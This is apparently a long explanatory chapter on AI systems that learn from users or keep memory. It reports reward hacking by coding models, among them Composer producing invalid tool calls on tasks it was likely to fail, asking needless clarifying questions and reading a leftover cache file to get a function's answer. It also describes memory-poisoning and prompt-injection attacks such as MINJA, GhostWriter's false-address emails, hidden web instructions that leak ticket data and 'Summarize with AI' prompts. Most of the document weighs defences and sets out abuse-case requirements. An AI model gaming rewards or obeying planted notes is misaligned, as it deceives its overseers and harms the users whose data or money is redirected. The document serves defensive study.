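
### Cursor's production loop

Coding offers a better test of learning from users, because a programmer can often see whether the result works. Cursor first tried the approach on Tab, a feature that suggests the next edit as a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate it with a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing a suggestion earns on average

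$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. Cursor reports that the new version made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that increase is relative, users accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), and the rate rose because the model left out suggestions they would have rejected.

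*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar loop for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's parameters. It then runs regression tests, which check that the new version has not become worse at things the old one could do. One of these is CursorBench, a set of tasks from its engineers' coding sessions. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version, or checkpoint. The cycle takes about five hours. The speed helps because training works best on data from the version being updated, and older data makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it is useful.

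In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The company's post reporting these figures does not include the number of users or the margin of error, or specify whether the changes are relative or in percentage points.

The post also describes two failures. In the first, Composer, which uses tools to read files and run commands, began to produce invalid tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because Cursor discarded any training example that contained one. Using the Tab rewards as an illustration, an attempt with a 10% chance of success would score $0.1 - 0.25 = -0.15$ on average, whereas a discarded example carries no penalty. Jackson and colleagues call the invalid calls deliberate, but training can produce them without any intention on the model's part if it penalises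 failed attempts with valid calls and ignores those with invalid ones. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

The second failure was needless clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so the model could avoid a possible penalty by asking a question instead of making a risky edit. The same incentive worked as intended in Tab, where it kept the model quiet when it was unsure, but it led Composer to put off work that users wanted done. The share of replies with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

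### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but harder for a model to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done, so they object to cheating, and each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

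That last condition assumes away the problem, since reward hacking happens when the reward does not match what users want, as in both of Composer's failures. The post does not say that users reported either failure, and it says monitoring caught the needless questions. A user may answer a needless question and carry on without reporting it.

Simulations can expose hacks too, if someone monitors more than the score. While training Composer 2 in simulated sessions, Cursor saw the model start to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or stop using any tool but the terminal. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the team adds rewards during training to correct habits like these. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more inventive hack on an artificial task. Automated monitoring tools caught the model using a leftover cache file to recover the definition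 of a function that it was supposed to work out for itself.

A better argument for live training is that simulations differ from real use. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Composer 2's research lead, said that a model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake and will try tricks there to get a better reward. He gave no figures, but if he is right, some behaviour in simulation is a poor guide to behaviour in real use. Jackson and colleagues also note that people are much harder to simulate than computers.

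Users expose a hack mainly when they can judge the result. A programmer who runs Composer's code and sees it crash will remove the edit or complain, usually within an hour, and the reward falls. But code with a hidden security flaw may run well, so the user keeps it and the reward counts it as a success. The simulated customers in the booking experiment similarly couldn't see that the booking had failed. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before a user checks on them. Users will then judge a finished result, which should make their verdict clearer, but they may look less closely at the steps behind it.

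Users also fail to expose a hack when they like it. People in OpenAI's A/B test approved of the sycophantic model, and Meta's users gave more hearts to the version that kept saying goodbye. But GPT-4o's users did help reveal the problem within days of the full release, since OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals it was watching that weekend. OpenAI does not say whether this feedback was ratings or written complaints. If it was complaints, the lesson for Cursor would be to read what users write as well as count what they accept.

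The argument fails completely for hostile users, who reward bad behaviour on purpose. Hilel and colleagues showed that a small number of them can be enough to change a model's behaviour. If the reward depends on whether an edit stays in the code, it is the same whether a user keeps insecure code to teach the model to write more of it or because the code works.

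## What changes when a system remembers instead of retraining?

When an assistant keeps notes, a single email can change its behavior, whereas the attacks on shared models described earlier required a couple of hundred ratings or documents and a training run. A planted note is easy to delete once noticed, but it may have no effect for weeks before it misleads someone who has never dealt with the attacker.

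### From a note to an action

A system with memory writes a note, stores it, retrieves it later and acts on it. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, sets this out for an agent that works in sessions. Let $M_t$ be the contents of memory after session $t$, $\tau_t$ the record of that session and $x_t$ the user's request. The agent retrieves notes before the session and writes new ones after it:

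$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t).$$

Here $\rho$ is the retrieval method, $c_t$ is the text it adds to the model's input, and $U$ is the procedure that updates the system's notes, such as extracting facts or merging old entries. The record $\tau_t$ includes the web pages and emails that the agent read as well as what the user typed, so a stranger can get something into memory without an account on the system.

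A planted note can lie dormant because many systems retrieve only the few stored notes that are most similar to the new request. A false note about a supplier's bank details, for example, has no effect until somebody wants to pay the supplier.

An attack has to get through every step, so its overall chance of success is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{written}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{written}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{retrieved}).$$

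If an attack has three steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 73% of the time. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns against treating the success rate of the last step as the rate for the whole attack. Across the two agents tested in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), attacks succeeded about half the time on average, and more often when an agent read and wrote memory more freely.

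Yang and colleagues describe how an attack that enters an agent's memory while it helps one user can later harm another. While helping an employee, a company's AI support agent searches the web for a fix, reads a page with hidden instructions and saves part of it as a note on what worked. Days later, a different employee opens an unrelated ticket. The agent retrieves the note and sends parts of the new ticket, perhaps including passwords, to the attacker, even though neither employee did anything unusual.

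In simulations, an attack that plants text in an agent's memory succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent stored its history word for word. The rate fell to about 15% or less when the agent condensed its history into lessons, because condensing sometimes dropped the planted text. But the tests of agents that retrieve notes by similarity used 300 rounds of exposure to poisoned pages, which few real agents would go through.

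### One notebook for everyone

When users share a memory, any of them can plant a note that changes how the system responds to the others. Princeton University's AI blog describes a demonstration with Eliza, an agent that can send cryptocurrency and keeps one memory across Discord, Twitter and other platforms. An attacker plants a false rule in that memory, and when another user later makes a normal request to send money, the agent sends it to the attacker's wallet.

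MINJA is an attack on shared memory that requires only the ability to ask questions. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, tested it on agents for shopping, health records and general questions. When staff ask the health agent a question, it retrieves similar past questions and the reasoning that answered them to use as examples. The attacker asks questions that lead the agent to reason that patient A's data is now stored under patient B's number. The agent saves that reasoning, and when a doctor later asks about patient A, the agent looks up patient B instead. Such agents decide which records to keep partly from user feedback, so attackers can approve the false records they created.

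On average, 98.2% of attempts to plant a record succeeded, and the agent followed the false reasoning in 76.8% of tests. Both figures depend on the agent having a memory shared by its users. Dong and colleagues argue that this design is common and cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting, but that setting lets OpenAI train on a person's conversations and does not add one person's notes to another's chats.

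In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) cite MINJA's success rates as over 95% for planting records and over 70% for the attack itself. They call the test conditions idealised, partly because the agents started with so few legitimate records. They repeated the attack on a health-records agent, using one pair of patients and 50 variants of the hostile wording. They then tested it with six correct records already in memory, two of them about the targeted patient.

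| Correct records at the start | Records retrieved per question | Attack success, GPT-4o mini | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| 6 | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| 6 | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 6 | 10 | 38% | 27% |

With GPT-4o mini, the correct records mostly kept the false ones from being retrieved. With Llama, the false records were still retrieved, but the model followed the correct examples instead. Retrieving more records undid much of this protection because the extra records included false ones. Increasing the number of hostile questions from two to four made little difference.

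Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be much harder in a hospital with millions of records. But they explain that the false records lost out to others that mentioned the same patient, which suggests that only records about that patient offer much protection. Similarly, honest ratings of the number 9 bus protect only what the chatbot learns about the number 9. A million records about other people would do little to protect a new patient with no history. The experiment added related and unrelated records together, so it can't show how much each kind helped.

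### A false address in the inbox

Private memory removes the attacker's easiest route, but an assistant that reads email still takes in text from strangers. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes an attack on such assistants called GhostWriter. In the paper's main illustration, an attacker sends an email claiming that a colleague's email address has changed. The assistant processes incoming mail automatically and saves the new address. When the user later asks it to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker.

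In one study, researchers adapted five existing memory designs to work as office assistants and ran each with four language models. Each assistant first built up a memory from a simulated working week. The researchers then tried 16 attacks through emails and calendar invitations, five times each. About 98% of the planted messages reached memory, and about 60% later changed what the assistant did.

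The 60% appears to count only notes that the assistant had retrieved. On the two models with the highest retrieval rates, it retrieved about 94% of planted notes, which would give an overall success rate of about 55% ($0.98 \times 0.94 \times 0.60$). The least vulnerable design treated its memories as examples of past work instead of established facts, and its activation rate ranged from 28% to 63% across models.

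Filters for prompt injection did badly because a false fact does not look like an instruction. One filter caught none of the attacks. A ChatGPT model asked to look for injections caught 85% of the messages that gave orders, but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. A false address can be worded exactly like a true one, so a filter would need other evidence, such as who sent the message or what the colleague's address was before.

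### What companies have tried

Companies have already tried to plant notes in the memory of strangers' AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that its security researchers had reviewed 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts written for this purpose, from 31 companies. Many were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the visitor's assistant with a prefilled prompt that asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Free tools let a website add such a button by installing a plugin.

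This is good evidence that companies are trying memory poisoning, but not that it works. Microsoft used a fictional website to illustrate a successful case. It gave no figures for how many people clicked, how many assistants saved a note or whether any recommendation changed. It said the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The harms it described, such as a business owner losing the company's reserves on a recommended cryptocurrency platform, were hypothetical.

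Every case in the sample was advertising by a real business, including one security vendor, and none involved hackers, scammers or theft. Criminals could still be using the method elsewhere, since Microsoft was counting promotional links, and a thief could put the false information in the body of an email or document instead.

### Learning during a conversation

Test-time learning stores the effect of earlier input in parameters instead of notes. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, studied a chat system that updates a small adapter after each user message and discards it when the session ends. Each update makes the message's text more predictable to the model, so an ordinary user chooses the text the model trains on.

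A hostile conversation can weaken a model's refusals even if its parameters stay fixed. To separate this from the effect of learning, Feng and colleagues ran each of 100 attacks twice with the same user messages and settings, once with the adapter learning from each message and once with it frozen. Each attack had eleven messages followed by a harmful request, and another language model judged whether the final answer complied.

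| Model | One try, frozen | One try, learning | Ten tries, frozen | Ten tries, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 59% | 72% | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50% | 63% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 31% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 13% | 23% | 19% | 43% |

Learning raised the attack success rate by an average of 13 percentage points when attackers had one try, and by about 22 points when they had ten tries and needed only one to succeed. The ten-try rate more than doubled for the two models that had been hardest to attack when frozen.

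The increase depended on what the adapter learned from. Most of it disappeared when the model answered the same hostile messages but trained on other text, whether harmless text on the same topic or harmful text on a different one. In a further test, Qwen3 received only the final request, without the earlier conversation. The adapter alone raised the attack's success rate within ten tries from 5% to 35%, so part of the attack's effect came from the parameters.

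A safety classifier that screened messages before the model learned from them flagged all 100 attacks before the final request, on average between the sixth and seventh messages. Two other kinds of attack, which kept their earlier messages free of openly harmful requests, gained no consistent benefit from the updates. In these experiments, then, a classifier could recognise the text that made learning dangerous. A provider would still need to know how often the classifier interrupts honest users.

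Checking the adapter afterwards did not reliably distinguish attacks from ordinary conversations. One detector used perplexity to measure whether an update had made a fixed set of harmful answers more likely. It missed all 73 successful attacks on Qwen3, the model used for this test. The adapter mainly affected the model's response to the request at the end of its own conversation, so the perplexity of the fixed answers barely changed. Another version, which checked each update separately, flagged 80% of attacks but also 81% of ordinary conversations.

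The narrow effect also limits the danger to other people. With no conversation history, Qwen3 using the adapter from one attack complied with only 2.1% of the other attacks' requests, compared with 1% before any learning. But each adapter lasted for one session and served one user, so the experiment can't show what would happen if a shared adapter accumulated the effects of thousands of hostile sessions.

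### Small changes that add up

Agents that turn experience into general rules can form bad rules even if every experience is genuine. Suppose the bus company's assistant correctly notes that walking was the quickest way from the station to the hospital on the day of the marathon. If it turns this into a rule that people should walk to the hospital, it will give bad advice for the rest of the year, and fact-checking the original note would not have prevented this.

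*OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) turns this weakness into an attack. An ordinary user submits problems with correct but unusual solutions, along with warnings of disaster if the agent solves them any other way. The agent then adopts the unusual method as a rule. In one set-up using GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 91% to 40% on mathematics and from 87% to 43% on medical questions. An agent using the newer GPT-5.4 fell from 99% to 29% on mathematics, but only from 93% to 69% on medical questions. On tool-use tasks it still succeeded 96% of the time but took more than twice as many steps, so a test that measured only success would have missed most of the damage.

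Some agents also save skills, which are reusable instructions or programs for a type of task. In *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (2026), an attacker supplied 10% of the records from which a system developed its skills, and the planted behaviour entered a saved skill in 546 of 600 trials. This figure does not show how often the behaviour later caused harm.

*EVOMAL* (2026) found that coding agents spread poisoned skills themselves. Starting with eight poisoned skills, the agents copied the planted text into new skills on 20% to 42% of tasks, depending on the model. After 153 tasks, there were five to nine times as many poisoned skills as at the start, so deleting the original eight would have left most of them in place.

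A security check helps only if it covers the route by which the agent changes itself. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tried 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source agent framework with a security scanner. The scanner blocked one attack on the self-modification route, but the researchers report that all 40 payloads persisted.

Slow change is hard to catch even when a check covers the right route. Suppose an office assistant keeps a note of how much it may spend without asking, starting at £100. A check rejects any edit that raises the limit by more than 20%. An attacker prompts a series of 10% increases, and each one passes. After 25 edits the limit is

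$$£100 \times 1.1^{25} \approx £1{,}083.$$

A stricter check would only slow this down. Comparing each new limit with the original £100 would stop it, but somebody would then have to approve genuine increases.

Researchers at the University of Calgary examined 2,614 simulated attack sequences on agents with memory, as one of them explains in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*. The attacks included slow drift and hidden triggers, which evaluations of single steps could miss and which became apparent only in later interactions. The finding comes from simulations, but it is likely to hold more widely because, as the spending example shows, a check on one step doesn't measure how much earlier steps have already changed. Finding the problem before release requires tests that run over several sessions.

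Harmless-looking notes can also cause harm in combination. *DriftGuard* (2026) cites attacks that combine innocuous fragments, and argues that a detector should measure how much each retrieved note contributes to a change in behaviour. One simple way would be to rerun the request without the note and compare the results. This requires an extra run for every note tested, and removing one note at a time could still miss a harmful combination.

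### What the defences cost

The most direct defence is to record where each note came from and give notes from strangers less authority. Chen and colleagues distinguish permission to store something from permission to let it influence a decision. For example, an assistant may need to remember what a stranger's email said, but it shouldn't necessarily follow the email's instructions.

Torres and colleagues built this idea into a defence called AM-Sentry. In its middle setting, a language model gives each proposed note scores between 0 and 1 for its origin $o$, trustworthiness $r$, type $t$ and usefulness $u$. The system saves the note only if

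$$0.6u + 0.4r > 0.4 \quad \text{and} \quad t(1-o) < 0.6.$$

An instruction has $t = 1$ and an untrusted email has $o = 0.2$, so an instruction from a stranger scores 0.8 on the second test and fails. But contact details have $t = 0.1$, so a stranger's false address for a colleague scores only 0.08. If the model judges the address essential ($u = 1$), it also passes the first test, even with no trust. The rule would therefore accept the attack that Torres and colleagues use as their example. This may help explain why the middle setting still admitted at least 70% of the planted notes with most of the models.

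The strictest setting applies seven checks to each note, including whether it could cause harm, contradicts other notes or can be verified. A second model then looks for signs that the note has manipulated the first model. With three of the four models tested, this setting admitted 15% of planted notes on average. The small Llama model could not apply the checklist reliably and admitted 77%. With a further screen at retrieval, overall attack success fell below 12% for the other three models and to 20% for Llama.

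In the design that Torres and colleagues report in most detail, the defence lowered the better models' scores for matching the correct answer by at most about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama's scores fell further because it also blocked useful notes. Each check requires additional model calls. The simulated attackers did not know about the defence. Torres and colleagues chose the weights by intuition, so an attacker who learned them could look for gaps like the one for contact details.

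Recorded origins can also be wrong. A "Summarize with AI" link fills in the request in the user's input box, so a simple system would list the user as the source. Under AM-Sentry's scoring, a user's statement has $o = 1$, so it cannot fail the second test. The software would have to record that a link had supplied the words. Origins can get lost in summaries too, because a rule that the agent derives from a stranger's email may look like the agent's own work. Giving each summary the trust level of its least reliable source would prevent this, but the system would then distrust many useful summaries because of one email.

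Asking a model how much it trusts a note can't replace a reliable record. Sunil and colleagues tried a defence that combined such judgments with other checks. With GPT-4o mini, the defence rejected all 23 notes it considered, leaving the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 notes and gave each a perfect score, although 54 were poisoned.

Users can help by confirming notes before the assistant relies on them. The security company Forcepoint proposes storing each note with its source, a risk score and whether a user has confirmed it, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. The score rises if a note is worded to shape future behaviour, or if a new contact or vendor suddenly appears. This would flag the false address that AM-Sentry's middle setting could miss, but it would also flag every genuine new contact.

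The main drawback of asking users to approve every note an assistant wants to save is the attention it takes. If an assistant proposes 20 notes a day and one in a thousand is hostile, the user will see a hostile note about once every 50 days and will probably stop reading them. It makes more sense to ask only about notes that could redirect money, messages or private data. Even then, if a note contains a colleague's address, the user may have to phone the colleague to find out whether it is right.

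Contradiction checks look for notes that conflict with what the system has already stored. They could catch the false address if the real one is on file. But deadlines move and people change addresses, so the check has to let some contradictions through or the assistant will keep using old facts. If the false note is the first on its subject, the check won't catch it, and the system may later reject a true note for contradicting it.

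Expiry limits how long a planted note can affect the system. Sunil and colleagues reduced a note's trust score as it aged and ignored notes below a threshold. Suppose the score halves every 30 days and the threshold is 0.5. The system would then ignore a poisoned note with a perfect starting score after 30 days, but it would also ignore a correct note about a patient's allergy. A system could exempt important facts from expiry, but attackers would most want to falsify those facts.

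Expiry also fails if the agent keeps renewing the note. Yang and colleagues planted text that made the agent write it into memory again each round. The text stayed in memory throughout a test of more than 20 rounds, although older text was constantly being dropped. Every copy therefore has to keep the expiry date set for the original source.

Attackers can also exploit defences that learn from attacks. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a defence that wrote its own rules after observing harmful behaviour. An attacker could use a real attack to make it learn a rule that kept blocking the original attacks but also caused a lasting failure in normal service.

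Deleting a planted note after an attack may not be enough, since the agent may already have used it to write summaries, rules and skills. Chen and colleagues point out that although an attacker needs only one route to succeed, a repair has to deal with every place from which the influence could return. They coded 683 papers for their survey and found little evidence about repairing what an agent had derived from bad notes, or about whether the problem came back once the agent resumed learning.

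## How can designers turn likely abuse into requirements?

Staff can undo the effects of a bad note only if the system has recorded what it derived from that note, so designers have to plan for repairs before they build it. They usually start with a threat model, a written account of who might attack the system, what those attackers want and can do, and what they could damage. The designers then write abuse cases, which describe particular harmful interactions, and turn each one into a testable requirement.

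### Use cases in reverse

Software engineers often plan a program by writing use cases, which are short descriptions of ordinary interactions, such as a customer withdrawing money from a cash machine. In *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis*, McDermott and Fox (1999) adapted the idea to security, defining an abuse case as a complete interaction that harms the system, a participant, or someone else with a stake in the system.

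The interaction in an abuse case has to end in actual harm. McDermott and Fox do not count an attacker obtaining a secret key as an abuse case, but they do if the attacker then posts the key on a public website. By the same standard, "a user poisons the ratings" is incomplete until it includes the harm, as in "passengers miss the last bus because a user poisoned the ratings." The designer can then judge how much the problem matters.

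McDermott and Fox also describe each attacker's resources, skills and long-term objectives. Their example was an online laboratory where students practised breaking into computers. One attacker, the "Script Kiddie", works alone with other people's tools and gives up after about 24 hours. Another has an organisation's money and equipment and may spend 90 days on an attack. A defence that stops the first may be useless against the second, so a designer has to decide which attackers the system must withstand.

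Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl proposed a similar idea, the "misuse case", in 2000. *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, by Sindre and Opdahl, provides a template for writing one. Some engineers distinguish the two terms. Van Deursen and Cannegieter, writing in a magazine for requirements engineers, use "abuse" for attacks by outsiders and "misuse" for harm by legitimate users. The distinction matters little for a public chatbot because an attacker has the same access as everyone else.

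### What an early start makes possible

Sindre and Opdahl draw a rough line between requirements and design. They treat a customer's wish to prevent something as a requirement, and the way the system prevents it as a design decision. If a team records the unwanted event early but chooses a defence later, it can still consider every option, including leaving out the feature that makes the abuse possible.

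Suppose the bus company is still planning its chatbot and wants it to learn about service changes from passengers, who often notice a diversion before the office does. The feature would cost £5,000 to build, but pranksters could easily use it to convince the chatbot that the number 9 no longer runs. Checking passengers' claims would cost another £20,000 a year in staff time, bringing the first-year total to £25,000. The company might decide instead that the chatbot should look up all times in the official timetable and never learn them from passengers. Pranksters could still use ratings to make it curt or evasive, but would find it much harder to change the times it gives.

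A reviewer who first sees the chatbot a week before launch could recommend the same change, but the company would have to rebuild and retest the system. In a week it could add little more than a word filter, which won't stop a politely worded lie about a bus. Some early omissions can't be repaired. If the company has stored a year of ratings without recording which account each came from, it can't limit how much each account contributed.

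The argument for starting early is stronger than the evidence that abuse cases reduce attacks. McDermott and Fox had limited experience with their method, and Sindre and Opdahl had tried theirs only on small examples. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) cites better-known figures for Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, a set of practices for building security into software from the start. After Microsoft adopted it, reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91% between two versions of its database software. Those figures compare different products and cover many practices, so they can't show what abuse cases contributed.

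### Working through one chatbot

Sindre and Opdahl advise teams to describe a system's ordinary uses first, because the possible misuses depend on them. The bus company's chatbot will answer questions on a public website, suggest ways to finish a journey and remember regular passengers' preferences. Every night, the company will retrain it on passengers' replies and ratings.

The team begins by listing what abuse could damage. Passengers could miss their buses, and the chatbot's notes could reveal where they live. Drivers' reputations could suffer, and local businesses could lose customers to a rival that the chatbot unfairly favours. The company could lose money and the public's trust. The list should include people who never use the chatbot, since what it tells others about a driver can harm her.

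The team next considers who might want to cause this damage:

- A bored individual has one free evening, no money to spend and no special skills, and wants a funny screenshot.
- A coordinated group of fifty people shares instructions on a forum for a day and wants to see the chatbot fail in public.
- A commercial promoter, such as a taxi firm, has a budget and several months, and wants the chatbot to recommend it without anyone noticing the manipulation.
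- A targeted harasser knows one of the drivers, is patient, and wants the chatbot to tell people that she steals from passengers.

Then the team finds every place where outside input enters the update loop. It is safer to start with the files that the nightly training job reads and trace each one back to its source, because a team that starts with the chat window can easily stop at typed messages and rating buttons. The team might find that staff add passengers' complaints to the training data, or that the chatbot's own mistakes return when passengers repeat them. Tracing the notes the same way might lead to web pages the chatbot has read, and to links that open it with a question already filled in. In MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, the entry on planting prompts through public applications covers email, shared documents, helpdesk tickets and text hidden in images.

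The fourth step is to estimate what each attacker can do and at what cost. Suppose it takes two minutes to open an account and 15 seconds to rate an answer. The number 9 prank used 200 ratings from 50 accounts, which takes

$$50 \times 2 + 200 \times 0.25 = 150 \text{ minutes}.$$

One bored person could therefore do in an evening what the team had expected only from a group of fifty. If each account required a new phone number that cost £1, the prank would cost £50 and the bored person would probably give up. The taxi firm would still pay, because if a recommendation brought it 30 extra rides a day at a profit of £4 each, it would recover the £50 in less than half a day.

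The team also needs to know how far each change spreads. A false note about a passenger's home stop affects one person, but a false claim that enters the nightly training can reach everyone by morning. A change may also help people other than the person who made it. Microsoft pointed out that if a promoter gets an assistant to treat a website as reliable, the assistant may also rely on comments on the site, which anyone can write. A taxi firm that only wanted more customers could therefore help a scammer who posts in its reviews.

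Finally, the team works out how staff would notice the change and reverse it. If $r$ passengers an hour receive a false answer, staff take $t_d$ hours to detect it and $t_r$ hours to restore a good version, the number of people misled is

$$N = r\,(t_d + t_r).$$

If ten people an hour ask about the number 9 and the company will accept at most 30 misled passengers, it has three hours to notice the error and restore the previous version. If restoring takes one hour, staff must notice the error within two, so a weekly review of complaints would be too slow.

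### Requirements that can fail

Five kinds of damage, four attackers and seven ways in would produce 140 combinations, which is too many to write up. McDermott and Fox warn that teams end up with too many abuse cases when they include unlikely ones or separate cases that differ only in trivial details. The bus company can merge combinations that the same requirement would prevent. It might start with these four:

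| Attacker | Abuse case | Requirement | The chatbot fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bored individual | Teaches the chatbot a rude name for the central station, which it then uses with strangers | One account's input in a day may not raise the chance of any answer to other people by more than 1 percentage point | The increase, with a margin for sampling error, could be more than 1 point |
| Coordinated group | Makes the chatbot tell passengers that the number 9 no longer runs | Fifty accounts acting together for a day can't make the chatbot contradict the official timetable | Any of 3,000 answers contradicts the timetable |
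| Commercial promoter | Makes the chatbot favour one taxi firm | A month of a firm's input may not raise the share of answers that recommend it by more than 2 points | The share is more than 2 points higher than in a copy trained without the firm's input |
| Targeted harasser | Makes the chatbot accuse a named driver of theft | The chatbot never repeats users' claims about private individuals | Any answer repeats one of 20 invented claims that testers planted about invented people |

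To test the cap on a single account, the company trains two copies of the chatbot from the same starting version. Both learn from the same honest input, but one also learns from a tester who behaves like the bored individual. The company then asks each copy the same question $n$ times. Let $p_0$ be the share of unwanted answers from the clean copy and $p_1$ the share from the other. The chatbot passes if

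$$(p_1-p_0) + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}{n}} \le 0.01.$$

The square root is the standard error of the difference, and multiplying it by 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% margin. Suppose each copy gives 10,000 answers, with 50 unwanted answers from the clean copy and 90 from the other. The difference is 0.4 percentage points and the margin is about 0.2, so the true increase is probably no more than about 0.6 points, and the chatbot passes. Training is also partly random, so the company should repeat the comparison with several pairs of copies.

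This cap does not stop a group. If the effects of 50 accounts simply add up, accounts that each move an answer by 1 point could together move it by 50. To hold the total to 1 point, the company could lower the cap to 0.02 points per account, but such a small effect would be hard to test for. Even if both copies gave unwanted answers 0.5% of the time, the company would need about 670,000 answers from each to bring the margin down to 0.02 points. Testing 50 hostile accounts together takes far fewer answers, and it also shows whether their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects. By the rule of three, 3,000 answers without an error put the error rate below about 0.1% for the attack the testers tried.

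The promoter's test lasts a month because small changes can pass a daily check and still add up. The company compares two copies of the system that received the same honest input, so a firm that passengers like isn't penalised for being popular. This comparison works in a test because the company wrote the hostile input itself. In real use, the company may not be able to tell a taxi firm's employees from its satisfied customers.

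The test for harassment allows no failures because a single false accusation could endanger the driver. Averages would also hide the problem, because hardly anyone else asks about her and there are few honest ratings to counteract the harasser's. The requirement also prevents the chatbot from passing on a passenger's true report that a particular driver found a lost bag. McDermott and Fox recommend discussing such choices with customers, who can compare the loss of a feature with the harm that remains if they keep it.

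Sindre and Opdahl's template has separate fields for the worst outcome, what the system guarantees if it prevents the abuse, and what it guarantees if it only detects the abuse. A learning system also needs a recovery guarantee, because stopping the attacker does not remove what the system has learned. For the number 9, the guarantee could be that staff restore a clean version within three hours and that the next night's training does not bring the claim back. The company can test this with a drill in which it plants a harmless false claim in a private copy and times how long staff who don't know what the claim is take to find and remove it.

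McDermott and Fox suggest giving testers the same skills and resources as the attacker in the abuse case. A tester with one account and one evening can imitate the bored individual, but the company learns little from that test about what a taxi firm with a budget could do. If the requirement specifies a group of 50 and the real group has 500 members, the company has no evidence that the chatbot will withstand it. This gap is easy to see because the requirement states the size of the group.

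No company can give every abuse case equal attention. Sindre and Opdahl propose weighing each one's likelihood and the loss it would cause against the cost of preventing it. This works reasonably well for the taxi firm, but it would rank the harasser low because one driver's suffering costs the company little money. The company should therefore decide separately which harms it won't accept, however rarely they happen.

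### What the catalogues add

Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. Only five organisations said they had working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. One engineer asked, "If system is spoofed, what is the worst possible outcome?" The researchers therefore proposed a shared, searchable collection of known attacks, modelled on one that security teams already used for ordinary software. MITRE published its catalogue, now called ATLAS, later that year.

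ATLAS has grown quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies in the September 2025 version. Cunningham and Dotter report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026) that a project with industry that finished in April 2026 contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. MITRE now publishes updates monthly.

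The case studies can improve a team's requirements for detection. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS entries, includes one about a popular service for sharing computer viruses. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malicious software that locks people's files until they pay. The samples shared 74% to 98% of their code and all had the same creation time, because someone had used a program to generate variants of a single file. Some variants didn't run but were still classified as the same ransomware. The bus company could look for similar signs, such as 50 accounts that were opened within an hour of each other and rated the same answer.

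ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. MITRE labels a technique "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if people have shown it against realistic systems, and "realized" if attackers have used it in real incidents. These labels help a team set priorities, but they can lag behind events. PromptRiskDB labels memory poisoning "demonstrated", although Microsoft had found 31 companies attempting it by February 2026. The label may still be fair, since Microsoft did not show that the attempts worked, but a team that prepared only for "realized" techniques would have left memory poisoning out.

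The definitions also need some interpretation. MITRE's *Memory* describes notes in a "user-specific database", which doesn't fit assistants whose users share one memory. The entry on prompts planted through public applications fills part of this gap, because it covers text that affects several users. MITRE's *Poison Training Data* describes poisoned data that arrives through a compromised supplier or after an attacker gains access to a system, so a reader might not think to apply it to a passenger pressing a thumbs-up button. However, PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning* shows that the catalogue counts Tay's ordinary Twitter conversations as a route for attack.

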